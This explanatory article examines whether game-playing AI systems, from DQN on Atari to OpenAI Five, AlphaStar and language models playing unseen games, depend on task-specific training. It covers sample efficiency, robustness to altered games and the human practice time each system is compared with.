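# Game-playing AI and task-specific training: do general AI systems depend on it too?

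## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Game playing has been a testing ground for artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and over the past three decades programs have beaten the best human players at one game after another. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professional Go players, by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that experts had thought this level of play was at least ten years away. By 2019, other programs had reached the top ranks of the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2. None of these programs could play the others' games. AlphaGo could not have started a game of checkers, because it could only take in Go positions and produce Go moves. A person can start playing Go or checkers within minutes of learning about it, though badly at first.

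The claim tested here is that an AI system plays a game well only after someone has prepared it for that game. It is unclear whether this also holds for general-purpose systems, mainly the large language models behind today's chatbots, or only for the specialized systems that won the famous matches.

For the specialists there is little dispute. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, DeepMind's own look back at its work on games, write that AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training". The game researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues go further in a position paper: a language model that meets a game it has not seen faces "almost certain failure", in a line that Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes. Where language models do seem to play well, according to the summary of the same paper in NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still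 Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, the result often rests on software that engineers built around the model for that one game. (Verdicts like these need a date next to them. The models changed a great deal during 2026.)

The argument depends on a distinction between narrow and general ability. Narrow ability is skill at one task, or at a fixed list of tasks, for which the builders prepared the system. General ability is the capacity to become competent at tasks for which nobody prepared the system, and it comes in degrees because new tasks can be more or less similar to the old ones. People mean several different things by "prepared", and the claim can be true under one meaning and false under another.

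### How the two kinds of system learn

Deep Blue searched ahead through possible moves and gave each position it reached a numeric score. The later game specialists and the language models are built around neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold whatever the network has learned and stay fixed once training stops.

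Most of the specialists learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, a network might take in the pixels of a game screen and put out a preference for each button. Its weights start out random, so its play is random too. The training program presses the buttons the network prefers and records what follows, including any reward, such as points or a win. It then shifts the weights slightly, so that actions that led to reward become more likely in similar situations and the rest less likely, and plays again. Each shift improves play very little, so the loop may run for millions of rounds, usually in a simulation much faster than real play. In a two-player game, the program can play against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. According to Scientific American, self-play needs the rules of the game in place before training begins.

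The resulting network has weights that suit one screen, one set of buttons and one kind of reward. It is the product of task-specific training in the strict sense, which means changing a system's weights using play or data from the game it will be tested on. The learning procedure can be far more general than the networks it produces. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DreamerV3, a reinforcement learner that handled more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. It learned a separate network for each task, so only the learning procedure and its settings carried over.

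To train a language model, a program gives the network the beginning of a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The program then adjusts the network's weights so that the fragment that came next gets a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a large part of the public internet, along with books and computer code. They then adjust the weights further by training the model on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

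Using a finished model does not change its weights. A person or program supplies a prompt, which is the text and images the model receives at the time of use, and the model computes a reply. The prompt may hold the rules of a game, a picture of the board and a record of the last two hundred moves, and the next move can depend on any of it. A language model can therefore get better at a game over an afternoon with its weights fixed, because the record in its prompt keeps growing. It loses that improvement when the prompt is cleared, whereas a reinforcement learner that improves over an afternoon of training keeps what it gained.

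### Four kinds of help

Suppose someone writes a small game called Tidewalk this morning. The board is six squares by six, part land and part water. The player's token starts in one corner, a flag stands in the opposite corner, and the arrow keys move the token one square at a time. After every third move, land and water swap places, and a token that ends up on water goes back to the start. The screen shows no text, so new players have to discover the swap themselves. Suppose also that first-time players take about 40 moves to reach the flag, most of them in attempts that end on water.

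**Training on the game itself.** A team could train a network from scratch on a million rounds of Tidewalk. It would learn to cross in about as few moves as the board allows, and its weights would encode the three-move rhythm even though nobody had stated the rule to it. If the swap were then changed to every fourth move, the same network might well fail to cross.

**Training on similar games.** The team could instead train a network on two hundred other grid games with traps, timers and moving floors, freeze its weights, and only then test it on Tidewalk. This is not task-specific training by the definition above, but it still prepares the network for the test. How much it does so depends on how similar the games are to Tidewalk. If one of them has a floor that flips every third move, the network has effectively trained on Tidewalk.

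**Instructions in the prompt** can tell a system what it would otherwise have to discover by playing. Given "Land and water swap after every third move; reach the flag", it only has to plan a route. Worked examples can also replace discovery. Luo and colleagues describe a system, REGENT, that looks up recorded moves from a game outside its training and imitates them, with no change to its weights. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare instructions in the prompt directly with training on the game in gg-bench, a collection of machine-written games. The language model gets a description of the game, the current board and a list of valid moves, and plays against a reinforcement learner that has trained on that game by self-play.

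A **harness** is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory, offers it tools and carries out its actions. Some harness is unavoidable, since a language model cannot press keys itself. A general harness works with any game. It passes on screenshots, presses the keys that the model names, stores the model's notes, and may run code that the model writes. A game-specific harness contains knowledge or tools made for one game. For Tidewalk, that could be a reader that turns the picture into a table of squares with a countdown to the next swap, or a route finder that returns a safe path to the flag and so leaves the model little to do except repeat that path.

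Harnesses vary widely. The Center for AI Safety's *TextQuests* (2025), a test built on old text adventures, allows the model no external tools. Luo and colleagues report that agents playing NetHack, a very hard dungeon game, made nearly three times as much progress with a supplied library of ready-made skills as with single keystrokes. The agents had no training on the game in either condition. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

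A borderline case that matters for recent systems arises when a general harness only lets a model run code. If the model works out the swap for itself and writes its own route finder, the route finder is part of the model's play and does not count as help. Two systems in the survey by Luo and colleagues show where the line falls. Both build a working simulator of a game in code. Code World Models starts from written rules and some recorded play, while Twin has to infer the rules from the results of its actions.

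A system depends on a kind of help in a given game if, when that help is removed and everything else stays the same, its play falls below a level fixed beforehand. Suppose the level for Tidewalk is finishing within 80 moves, twice what newcomers need. One model reaches the flag in 12 moves with the route finder but is still wandering after 500 without it, so it depends on a game-specific harness. Another finishes in 60 moves with only screenshots, keys and a notes file, so it depends on neither the rules nor the special software. These results depend on the level chosen. If the limit were a thousand moves, the first model might also pass without the route finder.

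A tester can easily take away a system's prompt or tools, but nobody can remove from its weights only what it learned about one game. The tester must instead either train a second system without that game or choose a game that the training cannot have included. Training a second system costs far too much for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose language models at a given date).

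### Skill, and the cost of acquiring it

How well a system plays and how quickly it learned to play are separate measurements. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based his definition of intelligence on this difference. He objected to testing AI by its skill at particular tasks, because a developer with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can reach any level of skill at a task, and that skill reveals nothing about how the system would cope with other tasks. In Chollet's terms, a trained game player is a "skill program", the output of a learning process, and any intelligence belongs to that process.

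Two invented systems show how a ranking by skill at one game can differ from a ranking by ability to learn new games. System A has played ten million rounds of Tidewalk and wins 99% of the time. System B has played twenty rounds and wins 80% of the time, so A is more skilled at Tidewalk. Suppose each system then plays twenty rounds of each of ten new games, and A ends up winning 5% of the time on average and B 75%. Anyone who doesn't know what the next game will be should pick B, though A is still the better choice for Tidewalk.

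B does well on what is usually called sample efficiency, which is how much play a system needs to reach a given level of skill. People and machines can differ greatly on this measure. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of expert forecasts, AlphaGo had probably played about a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol about 50,000 games in his life. That is a ratio of two thousand to one, but AlphaGo ended up stronger than Lee, and these totals don't show how many games it needed to match him.

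Chollet's measure asks for more than a count of games. With its averages over tasks and over possible courses of training left out, the formula comes to:

efficiency at a task = (skill reached × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training situations did not provide, so it is zero for a test that repeats the training. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contained before it began learning. Experience is the useful new information that the system took in while learning. The number of rounds played measures experience only roughly, because the millionth round of Tidewalk may add nothing new. Chollet defines all three by the length of the shortest computer program that would do the task. No general method exists for finding that length, so the formula can guide the design of tests but cannot produce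 a score for an actual language model.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the tests that grew out of Chollet's paper, summarizes his definition as how quickly one can learn new skills. A tester can observe this whichever theory of intelligence is right, so for games it is enough to accept that efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

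The priors in the denominator cause problems for language models, which are trained on more text than any person could read. Suppose a frontier model solves Tidewalk in 40 moves, the same number as the newcomers. It has not depended on training for Tidewalk, so the claim under test fails in that case. It could still do poorly on Chollet's measure if most of the solution was in its weights before it started playing. People also have priors, from years of handling objects and playing other games. The 2026 puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 compares a system's action count with that of human newcomers, which measures the experience part of the denominator but not the priors of either the system or the people.

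### When a game counts as unseen

An unseen game is one that is absent from a system's training. This is simple to establish for specialist systems, because their builders chose every game used in training. Testers often cannot fully check it for a model trained on the internet, because developers seldom publish all of their training data.

A model may also have read about a game without having played it. The 25 adventures in *TextQuests* date from the 1980s, and players have been writing complete solutions to them for decades. Barring external tools keeps a model from looking up a solution during the test, but not from using one that was in its training data. Whether such reading counts as preparation is partly a matter of definition (it changes the weights using data about that game), but a tester who wants to measure discovery has to rule it out.

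Testing the claim also requires specifying what was new. Luo and colleagues distinguish a new map, which usually keeps a game's controls and rules, from a new mode, which may change the rewards or rules, and from an entirely new game. They describe a system called Gamer that reached success rates of 80.0% and 83.6% on two side quests held out of its training. The quests were from *Honkai: Star Rail*, a game on which Gamer had trained extensively. These are good results on new tasks in a familiar game, but they provide little evidence of how Gamer would perform in unfamiliar games.

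A game may be new to a system even though the system's developers knew what kind of game to expect and prepared for it, for instance by producing thousands of practice games in the style of a published example. Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, requires that neither the system nor its developers have encountered the situation before.

The best practical safeguard is a game made after the model's training ended and kept private until the test is over. Generating games on demand, as Verma and colleagues do, provides a steady supply. Neither method makes every part of a game new. Tidewalk is a new game, but the training data of any model trained on the internet includes descriptions of tides, floors that vanish on a timer, and traps that send the player back to the start.

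## Atari games: one learning method, a new training run for each game

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with games such as Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Its games suit research on learning programs because there are dozens of them, all with the same screen and joystick, and because an emulator (a program that imitates the console) runs them much faster than real time. In 2013 a team at DeepMind trained neural networks to play seven of these games from the picture on the screen. Plaat recalls that games researchers had thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for this, and that many students who tried them despite these doubts had confirmed it in their master's theses.

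### How the deep Q-network learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the system, which they called the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They published a larger version in *Nature*, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015).

The program turns each screen image grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and gives the network the last four images together, because a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The network outputs one number for each action the game allows (4 to 18 in the 2013 games). Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the points still to come if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on. To play, the program takes the action with the highest number.

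The weights start out random, so at first these estimates mean nothing. Learning improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one that becomes available a step later. Once the program has acted, it has the points r that the action earned and the next situation s′, for which the network computes a new list of estimates. Together they give a target:

y = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

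The discount factor γ, which the team set to 0.99, makes later points count for a little less than immediate ones. The program then changes the network's weights, θ, so as to shrink the average squared gap between target and estimate:

L(θ) = average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

For example, suppose the network estimates the value of moving left in Breakout at 2.0. The program moves left, the ball breaks a brick for one point, and the highest estimate for any move on the next screen is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so the old estimate was 0.485 too low, and the program adjusts the network's weights to raise it slightly. Over millions of these updates, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the points they led to.

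The program makes 15 decisions a second, and the value of a future point falls by 1% for each decision before it is scored. A point ten seconds away therefore counts for 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22% of its full value, and a point a minute away counts for about one ten-thousandth. This probably contributed to the system's weakness at games that need long plans.

Two other techniques keep the learning stable. In the first, called experience replay, the program stores its most recent million steps and trains on small random samples of them. Consecutive screens look nearly alike, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. Random samples mix old and new situations, and the program can use each step for many updates. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's own account of the system, reports that performance dropped severely without replay.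 The second technique, which the team added in 2015, computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network that the program refreshes only at intervals. Without it, every change to the network's estimates would also change the targets they are trained to match.

The program also needs to try different actions, so it starts by pressing buttons entirely at random. It lowers the share of random presses to 10% over the first million frames and keeps it there for the rest of training.

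### Forty-nine games and forty-nine networks

In 2013 the network's average score beat an expert human player's on three of the seven games: Breakout (168 against 31), Enduro (470 against 368) and Pong (20 against −3). It scored far below the expert on Q*bert (1,952 against 18,900) and Seaquest (1,705 against 28,010), which Mnih and colleagues attributed to the longer strategies those games require.

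The 2015 version covered 49 games, with 50 million frames of training on each. Because the program acted only on every fourth frame, this corresponds to 200 million frames of console output, the figure later papers usually give, or about 38 days of continuous play. For comparison, a professional games tester played each game after about two hours of practice on it. On a scale where random button pressing scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, the team counted 75% as human-level play, and the networks reached this on 29 of the 49 games. They did worst relative to the tester on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploring rooms and collecting keys.

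The learning method was general, but each network learned only one game. The team chose the method's settings through informal trials on five games and then kept them fixed, so the remaining 44 games tested whether the settings carried over. The program received the pictures, the score, the number of lives left and the number of available actions, but not what any action did. According to the methods section of the 2015 paper, "A different network was trained on each game", and each began from random weights. The network learning Pong therefore could not use anything another network had learned about bouncing balls in Breakout. Together, the 49 runs amounted to more than five years of play.

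Other researchers have since trained single networks on many Atari games at once, but training separately on each game is still normal. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026) used five runs on each of ten games for its main results, with 200 million frames per run.

### Beating the tester at every game took years of play

DeepMind's *Agent57* (2020) introduced the first system to beat the human tester's score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, though it used far more play to do so. Its network can play in a range of styles, from cautious point-collecting to deliberate exploration of unfamiliar screens, and a controller learns which style to use during training. This helped it succeed at games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where random button presses almost never reach the first reward.

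*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's full results after 90 billion frames per game, which is about 47 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. On Alien, a maze game, the amount of training made a large difference. Agent57 scored 3,094 points after a billion frames, less than half the tester's 7,128, and 252,890 after 90 billion. The paper's own system, MEME, reached 41,049 in 200 million frames, as many as DQN used.

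MuZero, also from DeepMind, instead learns a model of the game without being given the rules. It uses this model to predict the rewards of possible moves, and searches ahead through those predictions before it acts. Its main Atari runs used about 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play, and each game again had its own network.

"Superhuman" in this literature means better than a tester with two hours of practice, but human world records are much higher. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the leading system at the time averaged 76.67% of those records, on a measure that caps extreme scores so that a few easy games cannot inflate the average.

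### Learning from two hours of play

A second line of work went after sample efficiency. The Atari 100k test, which dates from 2020, gives a learner 100,000 decisions per game, or 400,000 frames, which comes to just under two hours. It has 26 games, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, describe as ones that need no advanced exploration or memory. The score for each game is

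(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

so that 0 means random play and 1 means the human reference. The human numbers are those of DeepMind's professional tester, as the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) confirms. The tester had about two hours too, which makes this an unusually even comparison of time spent on the game.

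EfficientZero, which is based on MuZero, was the first learner to beat the human reference on average under this limit. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160, and scores above the human's on 14 of the 26 games. DQN had scored a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959 on the same games with 500 times as much play.

BBF (short for "Bigger, Better, Faster") gets a comparable result without searching ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks a larger network as its most important ingredient, followed by many more weight updates per step of play, and then periodic partial resets of the weights, which keep the network able to learn. DQN made one update for every four steps, whereas BBF at its best setting makes eight for every step, or 32 times as many. Much of the gain therefore comes from doing more computation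 on the same two hours of play.

The averages cover a wide spread of results. In the score table of *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), BBF scores 85.8 points on Boxing against the human's 12.1, a normalized score of about 7. On Alien it scores 1,173 against the human's 7,128, or about 0.14. It beats the human on 12 of the 26 games, two fewer than EfficientZero. Because of this spread, many papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of results and averages the rest.

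Progress since then has been modest. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2, from 2024, as the best system. In the newest successor to BBF, from November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five BBF networks side by side and averaged their estimates so that their errors would partly cancel out. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Making a single BBF network five times as wide lowered the mean to 0.72. To save computation, they ran everything with two updates per step instead of the eight at which BBF does best, so the 0.84 understates what BBF can reach, and the 0.96 may not be a record.

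These results do defeat one version of the claim about task-specific training, the version in which a learner always needs vastly more play than a person. On about half of 26 fairly forgiving games, two hours is enough to match a tester who also had two hours. (The tester arrived with a lifetime of other experience, and the network with none, which if anything counts in the network's favour.)

BBF needs less playing time than earlier methods, but it still has to train on each game. It starts every new game from random weights, so two hours of training on Boxing give it no head start on Alien.

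### Changing a game after the network has mastered it

A network trained on one game may play badly after even a small change to that game. In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues at the AI company Vicarious trained a reinforcement learner on ordinary Breakout, then tested it without further training on versions with the paddle slightly higher or a wall in the middle of the screen. Its scores fell steeply, although the raised paddle would hardly trouble a person.

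When an altered game is harder, an agent's lower score could be due to the added difficulty, since people do worse at harder games too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard. The games' code is proprietary, so they could not edit it and instead overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Pong, they froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the player.

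The researchers tested six kinds of network that take in pixels, including DQN and a later design called IMPALA, on 17 games with one to four variations each. All had trained on the unmodified games for 200 million frames, but none could train on the variations. For comparison, about 130 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

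The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variation, as Blüml and colleagues report them.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent freezes as ball approaches player | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo, enemies and falling coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
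| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

The clearest example is Freeway, in which the player steers a chicken across a motorway. With the traffic stopped, the player only has to walk across. People doubled their score in this version, while DQN scored nothing. River Raid had no human comparison, but when its colours were changed, all five networks tested on it scored lower than random button pressing.

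People improved on 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that pursue the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the networks. It stayed above the human reference on average across the full set of variations, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

The human comparison supports a weaker claim than the paper's title makes. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most networks did badly on them, so the set overstates how often a small change ruins performance. DQN did slightly better in Breakout when all the bricks were turned red (144, up from 123), but the human study didn't include that variation. Participants also always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and could keep learning during it, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. The participants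 were beginners, and in Pong they were still losing heavily after the change, while IMPALA was still winning.

A few minutes of extra practice may explain part of the human improvement on Freeway, but it doesn't explain why networks that reliably crossed a busy road could not cross an empty one.

### Why an easier game can defeat a trained network

In Pong, the computer opponent always moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite found that trained networks use this guide to place their own paddle, which works well only while the opponent keeps moving.

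The learning rule doesn't prevent a network from relying on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. It reduces the error in predicted points on the screens that come up in training. On those screens the ball and the opponent's paddle carry nearly the same information, so a network that relies on either one gets the same score. The difference is also hard to see, because maps of which parts of the screen influence a network's output highlight the ball and both paddles, as you would expect from sensible play.

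Freeway probably involves a different problem, inputs for which training never corrected the network's estimates. In the original game, the cars move in every stack of four pictures. When the traffic is stopped and the chicken is waiting, all four pictures are identical. If the network happens to give "stay" the highest estimate for that input, the next input will be the same, and the network will keep choosing "stay" until time runs out. The study did not test this explanation, but it would account for the scores of exactly zero.

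In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey, but punching monkeys also scores points. The trained agents favoured punching monkeys and never learned to rescue the joey, so removing the monkeys takes away the way they learned to score.

Colour changes are simpler. A network that takes in grey pixels receives a recoloured paddle as a shape of different brightness, and its training never taught it that this is the same paddle. Blüml and colleagues tested this by giving some networks a map of where the objects were instead of raw pixels. One of these networks scored 259 on ordinary Breakout and 256 with the paddle and ball recoloured. The map removed the sensitivity to colour but not the other failures, and the same kind of network still scored zero on Freeway with the cars stopped.

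### Varying the game during training

The usual reply is that the networks failed because their training never varied the things that the tests changed. If a network trains against only one Pong opponent, it gets no more reward for relying on the ball than for relying on the opponent's paddle. If the opponent sometimes freezes during training, a network that relies on the opponent's paddle loses points, and the learning rule will push the weights towards relying on the ball.

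In CoinRun, a platform game with machine-generated levels, the player runs and jumps towards a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents often ran straight past it to the end of the level. They did this much less when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. Robotics researchers similarly vary colours and lighting in a simulator so that a network will cope with a real room, a method called domain randomization.

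Blüml and colleagues call such methods "partial defenses" that do not stop agents from failing once irrelevant cues disappear. CoinRun supports both points. Its levels differed in thousands of ways, but the coin's position stayed the same, and the agents failed when it changed. The Atari networks' training also included some variation, because at every step there was a one-in-four chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. This teaches a network to recover from mistimed moves but nothing about colour.

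So the reply is right about the cause, and the remedy is more training on a wider range of versions of the game. For Tidewalk, the invented game in which land and water swap places every third move, a team could vary the interval from two to six moves during training. The network would then have to track the swaps instead of relying on a fixed rhythm, and it would very likely cope with an interval of four. It might still fail if the water turned green, unless the team had also varied the water's color in training.

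## StarCraft II and Dota 2: the cost and limits of mastering one game

In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, much of the variety comes from the opponent. People invent strategies and abandon the ones that lose, so a program trained against only a few styles of play has the same weakness as an Atari network trained against only one Pong opponent. OpenAI and DeepMind both addressed this by having their systems play enormous numbers of games against versions of themselves.

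### How OpenAI Five learned Dota 2

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

OpenAI Five used five copies of one network, one for each hero. The network had about 159 million weights (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It started from random weights and learned by reinforcement learning, without recordings of human games. The training program judged each action by comparing its result with the one the network had predicted. The network played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the other 20%, so that it would not settle on a strategy that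 worked only against the latest version.

A game of Dota 2 involves about 20,000 decisions, and the result gives little information about which ones mattered. OpenAI therefore also rewarded the network for things like money earned and enemies killed, which OpenAI (2018) described as mostly the numbers people track to see how they are doing. An earlier bot for one-against-one games learned about ten times more slowly when rewarded only for winning. By June 2018, a reward five minutes away still counted for half its value, whereas for the deep Q-network on Atari, points a minute away counted for almost nothing.

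About 7.5 times a second, the network received some 16,000 numbers instead of an image of the screen. These included the positions, health and possessions of everything its team could see, and came through an interface that the game's publisher, Valve, provides for bots. Berner and colleagues took care to include only information a person could find, but the network got all of it at once, while a person has to click around the map. Drawing the screen in every training game would have required many times more computation.

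Human-written scripts also set the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. For a language model, the interface and scripts would count as a game-specific harness. OpenAI Five therefore depended on both training on the game and software made for it.

It also played a reduced version of Dota 2. Teams chose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed a few items that let one player control several units at once. The network reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, a little faster than the 250 or so typical for people reacting to something they see.

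### Results against professionals and the public

OpenAI Five lost to professionals in August 2018 at The International, Dota 2's world championship. OpenAI kept training the same network, and on April 13, 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation, and reported that the new version won 99.9% of games against the version that lost in 2018.

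To test whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat the system, which two games against one team could not show, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days that April. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before the main game had begun. Without those, it won 4,075 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

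Only 29 teams won those 42 games, so at least 13 of the wins went to teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five once. The average team played little more than two games, and teams won only about one game in 170, so luck would rarely produce a second win. The teams that won more than once either were far better than the rest or had found tactics they could reuse. The totals don't show which tactics worked.

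The tactics that beat the earlier one-against-one bot are better known. OpenAI reported in 2017 that visitors to that year's International had won by getting the computer-controlled soldiers to chase them around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. More varied training helped the bot, as it had the Atari networks. One test player kept beating it but started to lose after OpenAI increased the random variation in its training games, for example in the units' health and speed.

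OpenAI Five did generalize to playing alongside people without further training, even though it had only trained with copies of itself as teammates. This surprised OpenAI, which had considered a match with mixed teams for 2018 and assumed that it would require separate training.

### AlphaStar's human replays and its league

StarCraft II is usually a game between two players, each of whom gathers resources, builds a base and commands up to hundreds of units. Each player uses one of three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. DeepMind's AlphaStar had roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and random play would almost never produce the sequence of thousands of actions that a good strategy takes.

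AlphaStar began by imitating people. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, and then in 16,000 winning games by much stronger ones. This training alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from human play and, in some games, a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game.

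A smaller experiment, on one map and with one race, measured how much the human games mattered. The system reached a rating of 149 without them and 1,540 with all the uses of human data combined. The easiest opponent built into StarCraft II scored 418 on the same scale. OpenAI Five learned without human games, but its rewards and scripts contained human knowledge.

If AlphaStar had trained only against itself, it could also have cycled through strategies without improving, as a player can in rock-paper-scissors. The player learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again to beat scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even training against a mixture of all earlier versions did not produce strong players.

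DeepMind trained twelve networks at the same time in a league, and kept adding frozen copies of them as opponents. Three were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every other player. Three main exploiters played against the main agents to expose weaknesses, which the main agents then had to correct. The remaining six were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. By the end of training, the league had almost 900 players.

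In half of its games, a main agent A met earlier players, and the program chose a particular opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − chance that A beats B)ᵖ

where the exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that A beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01. A would meet the first 25 times as often. A simple average would hide a rare strategy that always beats A, but this rule keeps bringing it back until A can deal with it.

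Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar received data instead of pictures. The data included an overview map and a list of visible units. The final version had to move a camera around the map to get full information about enemy units, as a person does. It could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It also took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, on top of the time it chose to wait between looks at the game. The professional player Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, approved these limits.

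### AlphaStar's results

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The conditions favoured it, because it played one race on one map, had looser limits on its actions and did not have to move a camera, and TLO was not playing his usual race. A prototype that used a camera later lost a game to MaNa.

The stricter test came in 2019 on Battle.net, the public server, where the final version played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It used a separate network for each of the three races and played 30 games with each. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in the Grandmaster league and, on average, above 99.8% of ranked players.

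That is a lower standard than beating the best. Vinyals and colleagues used the same method to estimate TLO's rating at 6,334, higher than all three of AlphaStar's ratings. Their formula converts a rating gap into a chance of winning by dividing the gap by 568 and looking up the result on the normal curve. By that formula, AlphaStar would have about a 46% chance as Protoss, and 19% as Zerg, of beating a player with TLO's rating.

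The anonymity also protected AlphaStar, because opponents could not study it and come back with a plan. According to the paper, these games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. MaNa praised the final version but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### Practice time compared with a professional's

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in training. For a human comparison, *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, a copy of a 2018 report in The Verge, gives a figure from OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who supposed that it takes a person 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

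45,000 × 8,760 ≈ 394 million hours

394 million ÷ 20,000 ≈ 20,000

394 million ÷ 12,000 ≈ 33,000

OpenAI Five therefore practised about 20,000 to 33,000 times as long as a professional. At its average rate of 250 years of play a day, it played the equivalent of a professional's 20,000 hours in about 13 minutes. The ratio would be five times higher if each hero's experience counted separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) used this method to convert an earlier rate of 180 years a day to 900.

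AlphaStar needed less play. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) quotes DeepMind as saying that each network in the early version played up to 200 years of StarCraft II over 14 days. For the final version, DeepMind ran 16,000 games at once for each network for 44 days. If those games ran at normal speed, which is an assumption, each network played for about 1,900 years (16,000 × 44 ÷ 365).

| System | Years of play | Hours | Multiple of 12,000–20,000 hours |
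|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 45,000 | 394 million | 20,000–33,000 |
| AlphaStar, early version, per network | up to 200 | 1.75 million | 90–150 |
| AlphaStar, final version, per network (estimate) | 1,900 | 17 million | 800–1,400 |

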